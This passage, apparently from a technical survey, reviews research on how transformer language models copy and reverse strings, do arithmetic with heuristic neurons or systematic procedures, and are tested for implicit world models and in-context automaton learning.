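| Copy a string that may have repeats | no | no |

In theory, then, direction makes no difference. Finding the last occurrence is the flip-flop task in another form. The proof for strings with repeats is based on how much information must pass from the first half of the text, which contains the original, to the second half, which contains the copy. For any C-RASP program, the number of bits passed grows only with the logarithm of the length, while an arbitrary string contains a number of bits proportional to its length. The argument does not apply to strings without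 repeats because they cannot be longer than the alphabet.

Pretrained models did not show this symmetry. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each was its own token. In every pair of tasks, the models did better on the rightward task than the leftward one, or on the forward task than the backward one, at every length. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the models' understanding of words such as "right" and "forward" can't explain it.

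The same gap appeared in a more practical task, listing the entries in a software project's change history. The Llama models were almost perfect at keeping the original order but less accurate at reversing it. The Qwen models scored 10% or less on this task even with five entries.

A likely cause is that ordinary text gives models much more practice at forward copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context, and when a text repeats a phrase, it almost always repeats it forwards. (The "reversal curse" is a separate problem with facts stored in a model's weights: as Wang and Sun explain in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), a model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often cannot name Mary Stone's husband.)

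Forward and backward copying depend on different attention heads. Removing the induction heads left models unable to copy forwards but hardly changed backward copying. Removing the anti-induction heads stopped backward copying instead, with little effect on forward copying. This is causal evidence that the models use these heads, though it does not rule out that other parts of the network help select among several matches.

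Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, with strings of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between the directions largely disappeared. Fine-tuning for backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, as one would expect if pretraining had merely left them weak. On the longer strings, the model was perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and made errors on every other task. These scores include only runs that fitted the training data completely, so they show what training can achieve but don't measure how often it succeeds.

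Fine-tuning therefore removed the preference for one direction but not the difficulty with repeats. The pretrained models had copied strings with repeats almost perfectly up to 50 symbols, so the researchers looked for errors in longer texts. Even the smaller Llama and Qwen models copied passages of about 500 tokens from recent research papers without a mistake. On Latin filler text of similar length, with repeated sentences and shuffled words, they made sporadic errors. Almost every error began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens in different places in the text. In one case, a paragraph ended with "magnam", but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier. A model copying PNANT would make the same kind of error if it wrote A instead of T after the second N, because A followed the first N.

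About 45% of the distinct tokens in these paragraphs were ambiguous. Ambiguous tokens occur more than once by definition, so they made up a larger share of the running text, and many errors would have started at them by chance. But hardly any errors started at other tokens, which chance would not explain.

### Copying by position

A model could avoid this ambiguity by ignoring the letters and tracking its position. To write the k-th letter of a copy, it would find the k-th letter of the input. The distance between the two depends on the length of the string, but rotary encodings are better suited to fixed distances. In reversal, the distance also grows by two with each letter of the string.

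Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that language models copy by a mixture of matching contexts and tracking positions. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, to copy strings of two symbols and to turn lists of numbers into Python lists. All of them failed on many inputs well within their context windows, and accuracy often fell far below 50% on the longer ones. In another test, the models copied 1,000-symbol strings made by repeating a short block many times and randomly changing some symbols. They were less accurate when fewer symbols had been changed. Matching contexts would explain the errors on repetitive strings. The errors on long inputs would make sense if the models' method of tracking positions works only at familiar lengths.

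The more direct evidence comes from a small two-layer transformer. Some of its attention went to the markers around the input, which a model could use to work out positions, and some followed the diagonal pattern typical of induction heads. In the last layer, the model attended to the correct letter and also to nearby wrong letters at regular intervals. The larger models may work the same way, but Wen and colleagues did not examine their internals.

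They also proved that no one-layer transformer with the usual relative encodings can copy every binary string of up to five symbols, while two layers are enough for much longer strings. So the failures of large models probably come from training, not from limits on what the architecture can express. Their remedy gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row after each line break. If the copy is on the line below the original, each letter shares a column with its copy. One-layer models trained with this encoding on strings of up to 100 symbols copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times that length. The letters of a reversed string would not line up with those of the original.

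*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes another way to copy by position, called position hashing, which takes two layers. In the first, each position attends to a marker, either the start of the input or the start of the copy, and records its distance from that marker as a set of remainders after division by small primes. The model represents each remainder as an angle on a circle, much as networks represent numbers for modular addition. In the second layer, the latest position in the copy finds the input position whose remainders are all one step ahead, and the model writes the token it finds there.

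Suppose the primes are 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the model has written 37 letters, so it needs the 38th letter of the input. Dividing 38 by these primes leaves remainders of 3, 3, 5 and 12. The next position with the same remainders is 5,043, because the pattern repeats only every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions. The search doesn't use the letters, so repeated letters don't affect it. When the copy is complete, the next input position holds the end marker, and the model stops.

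Each remainder is the state of a counter that wraps around, so a finite automaton made of four such counters can keep track of the position. The counters have 36 states between them and together distinguish 5,005 positions. The model does not have to learn to run them, because the positional encoding supplies the remainders.

Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models with this encoding on strings of up to 2,000 letters. The models copied perfectly at every length tested in that range, including strings of a single repeated letter. Six-layer models, each using one of five standard ways of handling positions, scored at most 26% on repeated-letter strings near 2,000 letters. On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, the models with position hashing averaged at least 98% for every type of string.

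At 5,008 letters, their accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on moderately repetitive ones. A model that finds letters by their remainders should fail at just this point, because it cannot distinguish positions 5,005 apart. This failure is stronger evidence of how the models work than their high accuracy on shorter strings. Accuracy on strings of one repeated letter did not drop as consistently, ranging from 3% to 91% between training runs at 5,008 letters. This also fits the explanation, because a model that confuses two positions in such a string still writes the right letter unless one of them holds the end marker.

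Transformers without usable information about position cannot correctly copy or reverse long runs of one letter. Guo and colleagues proved that for a class of transformers with limited numerical precision, including those without positional encodings, there is a length beyond which adding one more copy of the same letter doesn't change the prediction. In effect, the model is in a state that leads back to itself, so if it correctly writes the letter again there, it will keep writing it until it runs out of context.

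GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 made similar errors, although the theorem doesn't cover their encodings. They copied random letters almost perfectly at lengths up to 3,000, but when copying long runs of a single letter, they sometimes stopped early or wrote the letter far too many times. Qwen3.5 sometimes returned nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested only copying. To reverse a string by the same method, the second layer would have to subtract the number of letters already written from the string's length, instead of adding one to that number.

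### Training on progressively longer strings

In *Born a Transformer*, fine-tuning on strings of up to 100 symbols did not give perfect reversal at lengths of up to 200 when the strings contained repeats. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) extended reversal much further beyond the initial training length by training a model on its own answers. A transformer with 14 million parameters and no positional encodings was first trained to reverse strings of 1 to 10 digits. It then reversed 50,000 strings of 11 digits, and its answers, right or wrong, became training data for the next round. Each round increased the string length by one digit. After about 100 rounds, the model perfectly reversed strings of over 120 digits. The same procedure worked for copying.

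The procedure depends on the model being nearly always right on strings one digit longer than those it has trained on. On harder tasks, such as multiplication, mistakes accumulated from round to round unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers.

By the end, the model had trained on strings of more than 100 digits, so this result isn't length generalization in the usual sense, though nobody supplied correct answers for strings longer than 10 digits. The result is also consistent with the theory about strings with repeats. The digits were random, and fewer than 1% of random 120-digit strings contain the same six-digit block twice, so a model that matched the last six digits would rarely encounter an ambiguous context. A test on strings with long repeated blocks could show whether the model had learned to track positions.

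Training on a related task can also help with longer strings. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to reverse a string of up to 16 letters and switch its upper and lower case. The models did not handle longer strings after this training alone, but they often did when they were also trained on reversal and case switching separately, with strings of up to 32 letters. The results varied between training runs. Combining copying with reversal gave no such benefit, which fits the evidence that forward and backward copying use different attention heads.

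### Reversing words

The attention heads in these examples copy tokens, so they can reverse a word only if each letter is a separate token. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", copying the tokens backwards gives "berrystraw" instead of "yrrebwarts". *PTP* (2026) reverses token order to train a model that predicts text backwards, because reversing the letters or words before tokenizing can produce different tokens.

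If a whole word is one token, access to earlier positions doesn't help a model reverse it, because all the letters are at the same position. Spelling the word out first helps, as it does with counting letters, because it turns the task into the one that anti-induction heads can solve. Tokenization also affects copying. One OpenAI tokenizer splits a run of 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each, so a model that copies one token too many writes four extra letters.

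Models also have trouble finding items by counting from the end of a list. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last letter of "X, V, Z, Y" without letting it reason first, and it was wrong 27% of the time. With lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found the n-th letter from the start in 84% of cases but the n-th from the end in only 16%, although it could say how many items such lists contained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model stores each item's position from the start, so counting from the end requires a subtraction.

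These scores do not show how well the models reverse strings. A model that uses anti-induction heads only has to find the letter that comes before the one it has just written in the original string, without knowing how far either is from the end. It could therefore reverse a list correctly and still fail to name the second-to-last item. Written reasoning helps with the counting, and raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on finding items and positions, forwards and backwards, from 63% to 94%.

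All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models tended to write code for the copying and retrieval tasks until Veitsman and colleagues told them not to.

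## Telling an algorithm from heuristics and memorization

A model that copies a string by matching the last few letters gets most strings right but can fail on strings with long repeated blocks. It has learned a heuristic that works beyond memorized strings but not on every string. When a model's answers are correct, it may have memorized them, combined rules that each cover some of the cases, or followed a general procedure.

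### Three ways to add 47 and 38

A model with enough capacity could store the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, such as 85 for 47 + 38.

The model could also combine heuristics. A number in the forties plus a number in the thirties is between 70 and 88. If their last digits are 7 and 8, the sum ends in 5, so it is 75 or 85. A third rule is that the sum is at least 80 when both last digits are 5 or more, so the answer must be 85.

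The procedure taught in schools adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The three methods give the same answer for this sum but lead to different predictions elsewhere.

| | Stored answers | Heuristics | Carrying procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums missing from training | Chance | Mostly right, with errors where rules are missing or weak | Right |
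| Three-digit sums | Chance | Perhaps the right last digit but the wrong size | Right, if the model can repeat the step |
| One component switched off | Only the sums stored there fail | Sums that the rule covers become less accurate | Every sum that needs the step fails |
| Carry changed from 0 to 1 | No carry to change | No single carry to change | The answer rises by 10 in every sum |

The differences are partly a matter of degree. The carrying procedure also needs a stored table, for the 100 sums of single digits, just as an automaton needs its transition table. It is general because it uses the same small table for every pair of digits. A large enough collection of heuristics would get all 8,100 sums right. It would fail on longer inputs, but a model with a real procedure can fail on them too.

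### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with heuristics. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, which was right on 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications with numbers up to 300.

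Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. That makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, too few for the model to have a separate neuron for each of the 90,601 additions with numbers from 0 to 300.

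The researchers then plotted when each neuron is active and which answers it makes more likely. They sorted the neurons into five types:

- Range neurons are active when a number or the result lies in an interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Modulo neurons are active when a number or the result has a certain remainder, such as an even first number.
- Pattern neurons are active for certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
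- Identical-operand neurons are active when both numbers are the same.
- Multi-result neurons, which occur only in division, promote two to four unrelated answers.

A neuron matched a heuristic if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one heuristic.

Several neurons can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron promotes all numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers that end in 8, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number that all three promote is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

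To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. On prompts that the heuristic covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. In another test, they chose neurons for each prompt separately, based only on which heuristics should apply to it. Switching these off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated heuristics.

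They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that respond too weakly rather than from missing rules. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training, and they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

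These results are strong evidence against a stored table but weaker evidence against a general procedure, because a procedure could also be built from neurons that each handle certain remainders or ranges. Switching off the neurons for even numbers would damage sums with even numbers in either case. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types by hand, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

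### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model had memorized "226 − 68 =" as a piece of text, that would not help it solve the same subtraction in a word problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, use the same neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code.

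They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top in all three. In the 8B model, the overlap was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing random ones had little effect. With larger sets of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the shared neurons alone preserved nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.

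The format still affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. For problems that the model solved in another format but not in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

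The 97% is weak evidence about how the model computes the answer, because the copied activations come from the half of the network that produces it. By the later layers, they already carry the correct answer from the successful run, so copying them should fix the error however the model computed that answer. The experiment shows that the formats share a route to the output, which counts against separate memorized texts, but heuristics and general procedures could both use such a route.

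The individual rules were also less stable than the set of neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the 8B model had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operators. Partial agreement was much higher than chance. Still, if the same neuron often matches different rules in different formats, the rules may only roughly describe what it does.

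### Narrow neurons that add up to a procedure

A neuron that looks like a heuristic on its own may be one part of a systematic computation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue for this view of how models add and subtract. They looked for separate groups of neurons, with each group producing one digit of the answer, in models that include Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B. In these three models, a number such as 347 is a single token, so the input doesn't separate its digits.

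To test a group, researchers replaced its activations with those from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Moving only the units group from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573, and it did. The table shows how often such swaps produced exactly the predicted sum.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
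| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When a swap changed the answer, it mostly changed the intended digit. But many swaps failed, and in Llama 3 8B the groups included about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which the digits are independent, so a collection of heuristics with separate rules for each digit could pass the same test.

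Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues describe one that combines two conditions, that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and that the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By itself, this neuron looks like a narrow modulo heuristic. But each neuron with period 5 also outputs a vector in a shared plane, with its own direction and a length that depends on its activation. These vectors add up to one whose angle encodes the sum modulo 5. Groups of neurons with other periods do the same in separate planes.

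*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses the Chinese remainder theorem to give a mathematical account of how such neurons can work together in small networks trained on modular addition. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar even when the modulus is prime and has no such factors. In a network for addition modulo 67, a neuron may respond almost equally to numbers that are six apart. It picks out a loose set of candidates that includes the answer, and neurons with other spacings narrow the set down.

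The paper proves that the number of spacings needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. It also argues that the "clock" and "pizza" networks, which earlier researchers had treated as using different algorithms, both use this one. Neurons with different activity patterns can thus be part of the same general method.

Switching neurons off cannot distinguish a bag of heuristics from a systematic computation, because in either case the damage should fall on particular groups of problems. A formula that predicts what each neuron does on numbers not used to find the formula would be more useful evidence. If the computation is systematic, the period-5 neurons should cover all five remainders in the same way, whereas a bag of heuristics would probably have gaps and exceptions.

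Interventions should also produce exact, predictable answers. Carries are a good test because they link the digits. Suppose we move the units group from 261 + 512, which has no carry, into 347 + 238 = 585, which has one. The answer should be 573 if the group also controls the carry, and 583 if it controls only the last digit.

For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence favours a systematic computation, because Feucht and colleagues could move sums between unrelated tasks and often get the number they predicted. However, the periods they found go up to only 100, so they do not distinguish 14 from 114. Neither they nor Baeumel and colleagues studied multiplication or division, so a bag of heuristics may still be the better description there.

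### Does a model merge and separate the right prefixes?

When the correct automaton is known, one can test a model's states without examining the model's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with distinguishing continuations. The paper starts from the problem that a model can produce legal next steps without tracking the state. In its example, a version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full.

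Compression precision tests pairs of prefixes that lead to the same state. A pair passes if the model allows the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. For parity, the prefixes 1 and 111 both lead to Odd, so a model that lets the string end after one but not the other fails on that pair.

The distinction measures use pairs of prefixes that lead to different states, such as 1 and 11, and the shortest continuations that are legal after one prefix but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as legal only after the right prefix. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

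Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the automaton has about 21 million states. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games.

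In the last column of the table, a random legal move replaced the model's move at 10% of steps, and the model had to continue from there.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
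| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The shortest-route model also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, which rules out a stored table of routes. But with detours at 1% of steps, its share of valid routes fell to 69%. Training routes had about 40 tokens on average, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour at that rate. A single detour therefore seems to have made most of the affected routes invalid.

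The training data probably explains much of this. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the model has no examples of recovering from one. Transformers trained only on strings that belong to a language fail to learn its garbage state for a similar reason.

The random-walk model is harder to interpret. It failed half the compression tests, but 97% of its routes were valid even when half of its moves were replaced. The compression test is strict, because a pair of prefixes fails if any of 30 continuations sampled after one prefix contains a token with less than 1% probability under the model after the other. If each continuation had a 2% chance of failing, only about 55% of pairs would pass. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests the failures are not mainly rare errors.

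The street map implied by the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. A control map, drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real map. The model's errors are therefore not just random noise on top of a correct map.

The measures gave similar results for language models on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of 0.21. Compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 across the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

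One weakness of the method is that the tester has to choose a probability threshold below which a token counts as forbidden, because a language model gives almost every token some probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a threshold-free test based on adversarial sequences.

A good score also doesn't show how the model finds the state. The synthetic Othello model passed nearly every test, but Nikankin and colleagues cite separate 2024 work that found that an Othello model from the same original research predicts legal moves using many heuristics. With enough training on varied games, heuristics can apparently cover so many cases that the outputs look like those of the correct automaton.

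### Random automata in the prompt

Those models learned their automata during training. A language model may also have to infer a new automaton from examples in its prompt. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested this with randomly sampled three-state automata over the letters a, b and c, so that a model would be unlikely to be able to rely on a familiar rule.

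In the transducer task, the model saw 30 letters, each followed by a 1 if the automaton was in an accepting state and a 0 otherwise, and had to predict the last digit. In the completion task, it saw 30 accepted strings of ten letters and had to complete a new string so that the automaton would accept it.

The comparison models were n-gram predictors, which find earlier occurrences of the last n − 1 tokens and predict what followed them. An n-gram predictor is a heuristic because it doesn't track a state. Suppose the letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the automaton accepts when their sum is divisible by 3. The remainder is 1 after "1b0" and 2 after "1c0", so a further b leads to different outputs. A 5-gram can distinguish these cases. But if several a's, which add nothing to the sum, come in between, the earlier b or c is no longer among the last four tokens.

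| Method | Completion | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every three-state automaton | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Best language model without hints | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| GPT-5 without hints | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, best prompt describing the structure | 87.5% | 96.7% |

Without hints, every language model did worse than the 4-gram. The researchers conclude that models learn particular languages but not a general theory of language. The last row suggests a narrower explanation for GPT-5: it could work out the transition table but had not identified what kind of rule to look for. Once the prompt explained that a three-state machine produced the outputs, GPT-5 did as well on the transducer task as a search over every automaton.

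Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning about the divisible-by-3 automaton often contained correct but incomplete rules. It noticed that `a` changes nothing and that `b` or `c` turns a 1 into a 0, but these rules don't cover the case where the last output was 0. In the 60 explanations that the researchers read, it never identified the rule as a sum modulo 3, even though the prompt had described the machine's structure as a puzzle about rooms.

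The researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, and several generations of models have followed since its release in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In Dai and Fan's counting study, the newer GPT-5.6 Terra reliably followed a four-state automaton when given its transition table, but that task doesn't require finding the rule.

### What each test can rule out

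The next table ranks the tests from weakest to strongest as evidence that a model follows a particular procedure. Probes rank low because they recovered the intersection even from taxi models that could fail after a detour. Removing components ranks below swapping them because a drop in accuracy after removal shows only that the components matter, while a swap can test what they represent.

A swap is most informative when it produces the exact answer that the procedure predicts. In the image model that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes, copying activations from a picture with four shapes into one with a single shape raised the count to 2 or 3, but never to 4. The activations affected the count, but they did not hold the total that a simple "stored count" explanation would require.

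| Test | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar inputs | Failure to learn the task | Stored answers, heuristics or a procedure |
| Accuracy on new inputs of the same kind | A table of the training answers | Heuristics that cover this kind of input |
| A simple probe for the state | Absence of the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Accuracy on much longer inputs | Stored answers and rules tied to one length | Which general method the model uses |
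| Same-state and different-state prefixes, with detours | Many wrong states that ordinary accuracy misses | How the model computes the states |
| Removing components | Components that play no part | Whether they are separate rules or parts of one procedure |
| Swapping a state and predicting the exact answer | Methods in which that state has no effect | Other routes to the answer, or a spurious match from a flexible search |

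A failure on longer inputs or in a swap can have several explanations. But if a model gives different outputs after two prefixes that lead to the same state, its outputs do not match the automaton exactly, whatever the cause.
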